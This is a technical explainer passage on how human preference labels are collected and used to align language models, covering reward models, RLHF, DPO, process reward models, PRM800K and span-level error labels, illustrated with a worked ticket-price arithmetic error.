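# Fine-grained and multi-source human preference labels for aligning language models

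## What a preference label records and what it leaves out

A preference label records a judgement of how good all or part of a language model's output is. The judgement can rate one output ("this answer is wrong") or compare two ("A is better than B"). Developers use these labels to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions usefully. Most commonly, a person reads two whole answers and picks the one they prefer.

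A preference label records which of two answers someone chose. It is cheap to collect and easy to train on, but it leaves out which sentence was false, how much better the chosen answer was, and whether either answer was good. Researchers have tried to get more information from human judgement in two ways. One is to label smaller units, such as a single reasoning step or a marked phrase. The other is to combine labels from several sources, such as people and other language models. Both depart from a standard method, so we describe that method first.

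### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their project at OpenAI produced InstructGPT, whose three training stages later work has largely kept. In the first stage, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them.

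Next, the imitating model answers each prompt several times, and a person ranks the answers. The answers differ because the model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. The usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of asking people to write more sample answers, which Lambert gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

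Nobody can rank every answer that a model will produce during training. The team therefore fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r, in place of the annotator's verdict. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

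P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and the second form follows from dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)). If the two scores are equal, people should choose A half the time. If A scores one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. Fitting the reward model means making the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs.

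Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The InstructGPT team had to set a zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, that is, training by trial and reward. The policy (the model in training) writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, in this case PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to it. The quantity to maximise is then

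average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

with both averages over the policy's own answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from where it began, and β sets the price of drifting. Without that price the policy would wander off to kinds of text on which the reward model has never seen a human judgement and its scores are unreliable. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

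A shorter route skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution, π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The term Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone, for a pair in which the annotator chose A over B:

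loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely at each training step. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards put in the wrong order. With either method, people contribute only a list of ordered pairs to this part of the training.

### One wrong answer and its possible labels

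Suppose someone buys three 12-euro tickets at 25% off and pays with a 50-euro note. What is the change? A model writes:

1. 3 × 12 = 36
2. 25% of 36 is 9
3. 36 + 9 = 45
4. 50 − 45 = 5

The right answer is 23, because the discount should come off the price: 36 − 9 = 27, and 50 − 27 = 23.

A pairwise choice requires a second answer. Suppose this one leaves out the discount and gives 14. Both answers are wrong, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either, since 14 is closer to the correct 23 but the first answer at least attempts to apply the discount. If the annotator picks the second answer, the dataset records "14 over 5". The entry would have the same form if the second answer had been the correct 23. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer shown may be incorrect.

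Strength of preference tends to disappear too. Many labelling interfaces offer a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but most teams reduce the result to a plain choice before training. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its training loss required a wider gap in score when the annotator had recorded a stronger preference, but Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed the term because its benefit shrank with scale. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider the missing information a more serious problem, and prove that no algorithm using only bare comparisons can systematically find the model people would most prefer. For example, one candidate model might fix the ticket sum while another slightly improves the style of a poem. Each wins one comparison on one prompt, and the data don't show that the first win matters more.

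The size of the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores depends on how consistently people choose one response over the other, so a minor flaw that everyone notices can produce as large a gap as a serious one. Ratings, say from one to ten, can record more than comparisons do, but they are less consistent. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, warn that different people give inconsistent scores to similar outputs, and that a reward model fitted to absolute scores can inherit the inconsistency.

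An answer can be marked wrong without a second answer to compare it with. A program can do this by checking one number against another, such as 5 against 23, and a user who clicks a thumbs-down button produces much the same kind of label. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes two methods, KTO and BCO, that train on these unpaired labels. It gives the full BCO loss, which pushes the implied reward of thumbs-up answers above a reference point and that of thumbs-down answers below it.

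A first-error label for the ticket answer is the number 3. It means that steps 1 and 2 are correct and step 3 is the first wrong step. The annotator doesn't have to judge step 4, which is difficult to label because its subtraction is correct but the price it subtracts is wrong. An annotator who had to mark every step would need a rule for such cases.

A marked span is even narrower. The annotator highlights "36 + 9" and may add a category such as "wrong operation". Another annotator might highlight only the plus sign, or the whole line.

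### Counting bits

The number of possible values limits how much information each of these labels can carry. A right-or-wrong mark has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit, and only when both values are equally likely. If a model gets 90% of problems right, the mark carries about 0.47 bits on average. A first-error label for a four-step solution has five possible values (one for each step and one for "no error"), so it carries at most log2(5), or about 2.3 bits. If half of all solutions are right and the first error in the rest is equally likely to be at any step, the label carries 2 bits on average, one for whether there is an error and one for where it first occurs.

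The ticket solution contains 20 words and symbols, which allow 210 unbroken spans. Marking nothing is also an option, so a span label has 211 possible values and could carry up to 7.7 bits. Some of that is noise, since annotators who agree about the mistake may still mark different start or end points.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) calls binary preferences "informationally sparse" and cites error labels on short spans as one way to make the signal denser, though its own method asks people for feedback in ordinary language. The number of bits is a poor guide to a label's usefulness unless we also consider what those bits describe. A full ranking of nine answers carries up to 18.5 bits, well above the span label, but it doesn't show where in any answer the problem is.

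Training has also worked despite low bit counts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's blog post, notes that pretraining can extract up to log V bits from every token, where V is the vocabulary size. Reinforcement learning with a single right-or-wrong reward gets at most 1 bit from an answer that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The researcher at first accepted the pessimistic reading of these figures, but then found the growing successes of such training hard to explain. The limit is real, but a small amount of information can evidently improve a model substantially if it is about the right thing.

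### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of an output caused its good or bad result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem in language models, describes it as a bottleneck both for models that reason at length and for models that act through tools, because a reward for the final outcome gives little information about which token, step or tool call was responsible.

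In standard RLHF, the last token of an answer receives the reward model's score, and every earlier token receives a reward of zero, apart from the drift penalty. The training algorithm has to use that one score to assign credit to the earlier tokens as well. Two common algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), give every token in an answer the same credit. If the ticket answer is marked wrong, they make the correct step "3 × 12 = 36" less likely along with "36 + 9 = 45".

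Over many samples, the damage partly averages out. Correct solutions also contain "3 × 12 = 36" and push its probability back up, while "36 + 9" appears mostly in failures. PPO also learns a value function, which estimates the reward still to come at each point in the text. A good estimate would fall sharply at step 3, locating the mistake without a human label there. Xiao and Zhu use this to explain why such sparse rewards have worked well in RLHF. They add that the quality of a text is often clear only from the whole, so a judgement at the end may be more accurate than a series of earlier ones.

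That defence weakens as outputs grow. By Zhang's figures, one reasoning answer ranges from about 500 tokens for school-level mathematics to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, and an agent making dozens of tool calls routinely uses 100,000 to 500,000. One bad call near the start then gets the same penalty as the dozens of sound calls after it.

A pairwise label can also locate an error if the pair is well chosen. Suppose the rival solution copies steps 1 and 2 word for word and then writes "36 − 9 = 27". The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the shared steps add the same amount to both sides of the comparison in the DPO loss and cancel. The loss then depends only on the tokens from step 3 onward. The annotator still only picks one of two answers, but because the answers first differ at step 3, that choice becomes a judgement about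 a step.

### Two axes: granularity and source

Granularity is the size of the unit that a label applies to, and it has two aspects. The first is position in the text, which ranges from the whole answer down through steps and sentences to spans and single tokens. The second is quality, meaning a single property such as accuracy, relevance or clarity. The ticket answer is tidy, relevant and wrong, and an overall score combines those facts without showing how much each one counted. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) addresses both aspects. Annotators mark where an error is and what type it is, and a separate reward model for each type gives rewards at its own interval in the text.

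For reasoning tasks, the main divide is between outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result, and process supervision, which gives feedback on each intermediate step. The first is used to train an outcome reward model (ORM) and the second a process reward model (PRM). The names can mislead, because an ORM often outputs a score at every token. Lambert explains that an ORM is trained to predict at each point whether the final answer will be right, while a PRM is trained to predict whether each step is right.

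Finer labels improve credit assignment, but they also make labelling more complex and risk over-optimising steps that a correct answer doesn't need, according to Song (2026) in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build alignment data. In the ticket problem, for example, a good solver could skip step 2 and write 0.75 × 36 = 27.

The label source is whoever or whatever produces the label. When people produce it, the choice of people matters. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, and pairs of those labellers agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. A model judge is a language model prompted to give the verdict a person would otherwise give. With sampled continuations, a program has the model finish the solution many times from the end of step 2 and many times from the end of step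 3, then compares how often each batch reaches 23. A formal checker applies fixed rules.

Sources can disagree about the same step. Every line of the ticket answer is correct arithmetic, including 36 + 9 = 45, so a checker that tested only the sums would pass all four steps. The mistake is that the answer adds a discount instead of subtracting it, and only a source that checks the steps against the question can catch this.

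| Unit | Label for the ticket answer | Who or what can supply it | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two whole answers | "The other one is better" | People, model judges, answer checkers | Reward models, DPO |
| One whole answer | "Wrong", or thumbs-down | Users, annotators, answer checkers | KTO and BCO, outcome rewards in mathematics and code |
| Reasoning step | "First error at step 3" | People, model judges, sampled continuations, formal checkers | Process reward models |
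| Sentence, span or token | "36 + 9" | People, model judges | Locating false or irrelevant text in long answers |
| One quality | "Clear: yes. Correct: no." | People, model judges | Balancing aims that conflict |

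## How people label reasoning steps

A person who labels the ticket answer step by step reads each line, decides whether it is sound, and stops at line 3. Two teams worked out how to do this with hired annotators, one at DeepMind in 2022 and one at OpenAI in 2023. They reached different conclusions about how much the labels help, partly because one team could collect more labels than the other.

### School arithmetic at DeepMind

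*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first full comparison of outcome and process supervision on a task in ordinary language. It used GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems with whole-number answers. A program could check the final answers by matching them to the correct ones, but people had to check the steps.

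Each annotator saw the problem, the dataset's own solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that gave incorrect information, or one that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right answer. The team then labelled every step before the mistake "correct" and every step from the mistake onward "incorrect", so each label describes the reasoning up to that step rather than the step alone. In the ticket answer, steps 3 and 4 would both be labelled incorrect, even though 50 − 45 = 5 is correct arithmetic.

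Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the screening test, which required them to locate the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers agreed. For a fifth of the training problems, two people labelled each solution, and the team threw out all the work of four annotators who matched their colleagues less than 75% of the time. This removed about 20% of the data and left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. To make a small budget go further, the team had chosen only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong.

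Two annotators marked the same first mistake in 92% of the remaining duplicated solutions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.915. Both figures slightly overstate agreement because the team had used the same duplicates to decide which annotators to drop.

Agreement was much poorer when raters had to judge whether all the reasoning behind a correct final answer was also correct. They agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Kappa equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so these figures imply a chance agreement of about 80%. Chance agreement is this high because most such solutions are fine, and two raters who passed nearly everything would nearly always agree. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains one clear mistake, whereas a flaw in a solution with a right answer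 can be subtle. In one case, an annotator marked a blank line as the error in a solution the researchers thought was correct.

The study's main measure of reasoning quality, the trace error rate, depends on those difficult judgements. It is the share of solutions with the right answer that contain at least one wrong step.

The two kinds of supervision led to similar error rates on final answers. The outcome-based model started with five worked examples in its prompt, then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. The process-based model was trained to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. When each system took the most common answer among 96 samples, the outcome-based model got 23.5% of problems wrong and the process-based model got 22.3% wrong. When an ORM helped to choose among the samples, the error rates were 16.6% and 14.8%. The outcome-based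 model needed 1 to 4 tokens of human-supplied label per question, while the process-based model needed hundreds.

Reasoning quality differed more. The lowest trace error the team reports for training directly on final answers was 12.4%. The figure was 3.8% for what they call their best process-based method, which began with imitation and then trained on the steps that a PRM scored highest. One solution from a model trained on final answers reached the correct conclusion that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

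Raters checked only 200 right-answer solutions per model, so the gap is roughly 25 flawed solutions from the outcome-trained model against 8 from the other. The rates fall to 2.1% and 0.5% if both raters must agree that a solution is flawed, and rise to 22.8% and 7.1% if one rater is enough. The outcome-trained model's rate is three or four times as high either way, so it does seem to produce more flawed solutions, though the exact rates are uncertain.

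Human step labels account for less of the difference than the comparison suggests. The model with 12.4% trace error had never trained on human-written solutions. Trace error was 3.7% for a model that first learned to imitate such solutions, then trained on final answers, and used an ORM to help choose its output. For the model trained only by imitation, replacing the ORM with a PRM lowered trace error only from 4.4% to 3.5%, and final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1%.

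The ORM had evidently largely learned to judge steps as the PRM does, even though it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its step-by-step predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. In school arithmetic a bad step rarely leads to a right answer, and a network may find it easier to learn to check steps than to work out the answer itself. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other domains.

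### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) revisited the question with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many labels as DeepMind had. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, and the solutions from a version of GPT-4 that had not been through RLHF. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

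The interface showed a problem and its solution line by line, and the labeller rated each line positive, neutral or negative. The team had trained the model to write one step per line, so nobody had to decide where a step began. Labellers knew the correct final answer but, unlike DeepMind's annotators, didn't see a reference solution, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem.

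Collection had two phases. In phase 1, the model proposed several alternative next steps at each point, the labeller rated all of them, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen good one. If every proposal was bad, the labeller could write a step. This process was slow. The alternatives were repetitive, and some solutions kept adding reasonable remarks without making progress. Phase 1 produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total.

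In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelling of each solution ended at the first negative step. Before starting, each labeller had to pass a 30-question screening test by matching the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The team also hid 10 to 20 test problems in each of the ten collection rounds. They removed labellers whose quality fell too far and used common mistakes as teaching material.

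In one sample record from the public *PRM800K* repository, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The right answer is 40,000, but the model's 16-step solution ends in 320,000. The labeller gave 0 (neutral) to the first two steps, which only restate the aim and propose a plan. The third step equates 200,000 with 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the labeller gave it −1. The labeller also rated four alternative versions of that step, and the session ended after 278 seconds. The other 13 steps have no label, although ten of them correctly work out the prime factors of 20! and don't depend on the mistake.

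Lightman and colleagues give two definitions of "neutral" that don't fully agree. In the main text, neutral steps are ambiguous ones, such as a step that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix on labelling instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, a positive step is all of that and also makes progress, and every other step is negative. A subtly misleading step would therefore be neutral by the main text and probably negative by the appendix. The sample record fits the appendix, since the first step marked 0 isn't incorrect but makes no progress, according to the comment beside it. The ambiguity matters to anyone who trains on PRM800K, because they have to decide whether to count neutral steps as good or bad.

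### Choosing which solutions people see

A reward model learns little from labels on obvious mistakes. In phase 2, the team therefore ranked new solutions with its current best PRM and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones that reached a wrong final answer. The PRM must have been wrong about at least one step in each of these "convincing wrong answers". The team retrained the PRM after every round and repeated the selection.

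This reduced the share of solutions that ended correctly from 85.1% in phase 1 to 13.2% in phase 2. Good steps still made up 74.1% of phase 2 labels, because a wrong solution usually contains several good steps before its first error.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection makes labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Repeating the human collection to measure this would have cost too much, so they used their largest PRM to label solutions for training much smaller models. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the researchers used the scores to build training sets in which 80% were the most convincing wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. They then compared how fast performance rose with the number of labels under this scheme and under random selection. Retraining the selecting model between rounds, as they had done in the human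 collection, made the simulation unstable and brought no gain. The estimate is therefore evidence for showing people convincing mistakes, but it is little evidence for or against the repeated retraining that went with it.

### What the labels bought

The team tested its reward models by best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers to a problem and the reward model picks one. With 1,860 answers per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH test set. The other 4,500 test problems had gone into the training data. The PRM beat both an ORM and a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer, and its lead grew as N rose.

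The researchers also used recent American school and competition exams, in case the model had seen the other problems in pretraining. The reward models chose among 100 answers to each question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
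| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper gives the total as 224, but the counts by exam add up to 234. The PRM came first on every exam. The ORM did worse than a plain majority vote on all three AP exams, and beat it overall only because of its result on the AMC competition exams.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set roughly ten times larger than the PRM's, while the PRM trained on solutions chosen for their convincing mistakes. The team ran a fairer test in simulation, training small models on identical solutions and varying only the labels. These were step labels from the large PRM, a single verdict per solution from that PRM, or a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the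 best results at every amount of data. Single verdicts from the large PRM also gave noticeably better results than the answer check, because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

The simulation may also explain why OpenAI's and DeepMind's results differed. A small number of step-labelled solutions performed about as well as a large number of outcome-labelled ones, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. Step labels did better when both kinds of label covered the same solutions, and this advantage persisted as the number of solutions grew. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differed in model, problems and test, and a machine produced the labels in the decisive experiment.

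### From step scores to one score

A PRM gives one number per step, but choosing between solutions requires one number per solution. Lightman and colleagues use the probability that every step is correct. By the chain rule of probability, this is

P(all correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1 correct) × P(step 3 correct, given steps 1 and 2 correct) × …

The labels fit this formula well because labelling stops at the first error. The PRM trains only on steps whose predecessors are all sound, so each of its scores estimates one factor in the product.

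Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the ticket answer scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.60. Multiplying them gives the solution a score of about 0.11. Taking the minimum, on the view that a solution is as good as its weakest step, gives 0.20. The two results differ mainly because of step 4. The PRM was never trained on steps that follow a mistake, so the 0.60 is an extrapolation. It lowers the product by 40% but doesn't affect the minimum.

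The product also penalises length. A flawless solution whose steps each score 0.98 gets 0.90 if it has five steps and 0.55 if it has thirty. The product and the minimum can therefore rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has ten steps at 0.93 each, and another has three steps at 0.99 and one at 0.60. The second scores higher by the product (0.58 against 0.48), but the first scores higher by the minimum (0.93 against 0.60).

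The choice made little difference on MATH, where the best and worst results differed by four problems out of 500. With neutral steps counted as good, using the product gave correct answers to 78.2% of problems, and using the minimum gave 77.6%. With neutral steps counted as bad, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%.

With labels like DeepMind's, each score reflects whether all the steps so far are sound, so the last step's score covers the whole solution. Multiplying all the scores would count the same doubts about earlier steps several times.

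### Why the first error is a natural place to stop

Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first error. First, it makes the comparison with outcome supervision fair. Both methods indicate that every step of a correct solution is right and that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, so step labels add only the mistake's location. Second, it adds little work for labelers. Without an answer key, the only way to find out that a solution is wrong is to find a mistake in it, so someone who carefully judges the whole solution has already located the error.

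A third reason is that later steps, like step 4 of the ticket answer, can be valid in themselves but rest on an earlier mistake. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a model simplifying a logical expression. At step 2 the model drops a pair of parentheses, which changes the order of operations. Several later steps correctly simplify the wrong expression. They could be called correct because each follows from the line before, or incorrect because they can't contribute to a right answer. The researchers saw no principled way to choose, so they discarded everything after the first wrong step in each chain of reasoning.

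### Proofs, science and computer use

People have since moved on to labelling steps that can each take an hour to judge. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads and similar contests, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Most of the solutions (78.5%) answer open-ended questions, typically proofs, which have no short final answer to check. The benchmark contains 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

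Fifty-two annotators did the work, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They could consult the official solutions, the web, mathematical software and language models. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63, with the longest taking up to four hours. The total was about 510 hours, or about 16 minutes of expert time per step. The PRM800K labeller described above needed less than five minutes for an entire record. Each solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review. The published account doesn't include the annotators' agreement rate or pay.

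Pandit and colleagues also require each step to be justified, not just free of false statements. Annotators check that the conditions of any theorem a step invokes hold, and that a second case described as "similar" to the first really is. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim after proving it for only one input. The annotators rejected the step, but a fairly strong open model acting as grader accepted it.

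Omissions need a special rule, because when a proof never considers a case, there is no faulty line to mark. Annotators mark the proof's last step as incorrect if the gap is in the overall proof, or the step that states the result if the gap is in an intermediate result. A PRM trained on these labels would learn to mark the conclusion as incorrect, even though the reasoning went wrong earlier.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended first-error labelling to physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. The benchmark contains 3,595 solutions averaging 13.7 steps. Because 15 different models wrote the solutions, the steps varied widely in size, so the team had another model insert new line breaks before people saw the text. The science annotators had a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject. Each item took about 10 minutes and paid 2 dollars,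 or 12 dollars an hour. With three annotators per item, labelling the solutions kept in the benchmark would cost about 21,600 dollars.

Each of the three annotators named the first wrong step, the type of error and the reason. If they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their minds or reply, for up to two rounds. The team then discarded about 15% of items, either because there was no majority or because the final answer was wrong but the annotators had found no mistake. Sun and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the remaining items, but the rates they list for the nine subjects average closer to 81%, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Full agreement ranged from 72.0% on mixed logic problems to 92.1% on inductive ones.

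These rates are lower than DeepMind's 92%, but they measure agreement among three people instead of two, on longer solutions, and after discussion. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also lead to agreement because someone gives way. The rates are best read as a measure of how often people still disagreed after trying to settle a dispute.

Both benchmarks show why new human labels are worth collecting. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model trained on mathematics, scores 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error in solutions from ProcessBench, an older benchmark of mostly easier problems. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. The same model scores 37.3 on the olympiad solutions and averages 37.4 on science and logic.

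For agents that operate a computer, annotators have gone back to judging the whole attempt. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had models carry out tasks on websites, phones and desktop machines in runs of up to 100 steps. Three annotators per run, drawn from six computer science graduate students, independently read every screenshot, action and stated thought, then recorded success or failure and their reasons. Labeling and reviewing 1,128 runs took about 800 hours, or roughly 43 minutes a run.

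The three annotators were unanimous on 75% of runs. Senior reviewers discussed the other 282, and the team discarded 109 runs because of quality problems, leaving 1,019. The paper reports a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.797. That seems high, because any two annotators agreed 83.3% of the time, and at that rate the ordinary formula can't give more than about 0.67 for a yes-or-no label. When reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for a harder subset, they found that 18 had the wrong label.

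A single verdict on the whole run suits agents because they constantly make and repair small mistakes. Under the judging rules, a run with detours, retries or loops still succeeds if it ends in the right state. But a run fails if the agent gives the right answer without having found or checked it in the environment. Annotators also graded successful runs for wasted steps and unwanted side effects, and tagged failed runs with the kinds of error that caused them, but they did not mark where in the run the errors happened.

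### Where "correct step" stops being well defined

The first-error rule assumes that reasoning which has gone wrong stays wrong. This was a fair description of the models of 2022 and 2023. Models that reason at length often notice a mistake, go back and continue correctly. Imagine that the ticket answer went on after step 4 with two more steps:

5. No, a discount comes off the price: 36 − 9 = 27
6. 50 − 27 = 23

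The final answer is now right, and a label that ends at step 3 leaves out the most useful thing the model did. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, propose two rules. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach free of errors, is correct. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, similarly counts a step after an error as correct if it doesn't use the error as a "load-bearing premise", or if it retracts or abandons the error. A step that carries the mistake forward gets the same error type as the original mistake.

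Pandit and colleagues reach much the same result from a strict starting point. They refuse to give credit for errors carried forward, so after "1 + 1 = 3" a step that adds 5 and gets 8 is incorrect even though its addition is fine. A step that doesn't rest on the mistake can still be correct. Applied to the longer ticket answer, the rules give these labels:

| Labelling rule | Step 3 (36 + 9) | Step 4 (50 − 45) | Step 5 (the correction) | Step 6 (50 − 27) |
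|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Lightman and colleagues | Incorrect | No label | No label | No label |
| Pandit and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, *AudioProcessBench* | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |

The last row is the most informative but also the most work. The annotator has to track which earlier results each step uses, and in a long solution that amounts to reconstructing the whole argument. Yang and colleagues gave most of this work to a model judge.

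Exploratory steps are even harder to label, since they may not assert anything. "Let me try subtracting the discount at the end" is neither true nor false. An annotator can only judge whether it was sensible to try, and a sensible attempt may fail. PRM800K requires a positive step to make progress, which is hard to judge here because ruling out a bad idea is a kind of progress. DeepMind's definition is also poorly suited to exploration, because it counts a step as a major mistake if the solver must undo it to reach the right answer, and a model that explores will routinely undo steps.

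The problem affects reward models in use. Yang and colleagues tested three published PRMs on solutions with correct final answers. Some had no mistakes, and others contained mistakes that the model writing the solution had later corrected. The best PRM recognised 98% of the error-free solutions as correct but only 88% of the self-corrected ones. For the other two, the rate fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

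The rule for combining step scores can also penalize an answer that corrects its own mistake. If a PRM rightly gives step 3 of the longer ticket answer a score of 0.20, the product and the minimum of the step scores are at most 0.20, however good the correction is. Yang and colleagues instead rank solutions by the score of the final step, so a mistake that the model has corrected need not lower the answer's rank.

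## How people label sentences, spans and separate qualities

A mistake in a mathematical solution usually spoils the steps after it, but a false sentence in prose is less likely to spoil what follows. An answer about boiling water can contain a false sentence followed by a true and useful one. It can also be accurate throughout but leave out a fact the reader wanted, and that fault has no location in the text. People who label prose therefore have to record what kind of fault they found, as well as where it is if it has a location.

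### Three kinds of error

Wu and colleagues built their labelling scheme around questions that can have more than one correct answer. One question is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden. A model that was small even for 2023 received each question with several Wikipedia passages and wrote a short answer. Before any feedback training, it wrote that Meighen held office from 1920 to 1926. This answer names a correct prime minister but gets his dates wrong, because Meighen left office in 1921 and returned for a few months in 1926.

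Fifteen workers, chosen through a qualification test, highlighted each faulty span and labeled it as irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, absent from the passages, or incoherent. The team later merged these five categories into two types, one for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and one for incorrect or unverifiable facts. A third type was missing information, for which workers marked the passage sentences that the answer should have used. Workers also corrected the answer to fix everything they had marked.

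Each span could have only one category, and irrelevance took priority over falsehood, so a statement that was both irrelevant and false counted only as irrelevant. Of the marked spans, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% were factually wrong, but because of this rule the split is a poor guide to how often the model's statements were false.

Two workers independently labelled 300 of the answers. They seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they mostly agreed on whether a stretch of text contained an error. The team used this result to choose the length of text to label for each error type. A sub-sentence here is a piece of a sentence that ends at a comma or semicolon.

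| Error type | Unit | Agreement between two workers | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% (on pairs) |

The agreement rates include agreement by chance. In the training data, about 48% of sub-sentences contained an irrelevance error, and 75% of answers lacked some information. Correcting for chance with those frequencies gives a kappa of roughly 0.66 for irrelevance and 0.60 for missing information. Both are well below the 0.915 that DeepMind's annotators reached when looking for the first mistake in school arithmetic.

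### From marks to rewards

During reinforcement learning, the reward model for each error type gives its reward at the last token of each of its units:

reward at token t = Σₖ wₖ × Rₖ(unit ending at t) − β × log(π(t) / π₀(t))

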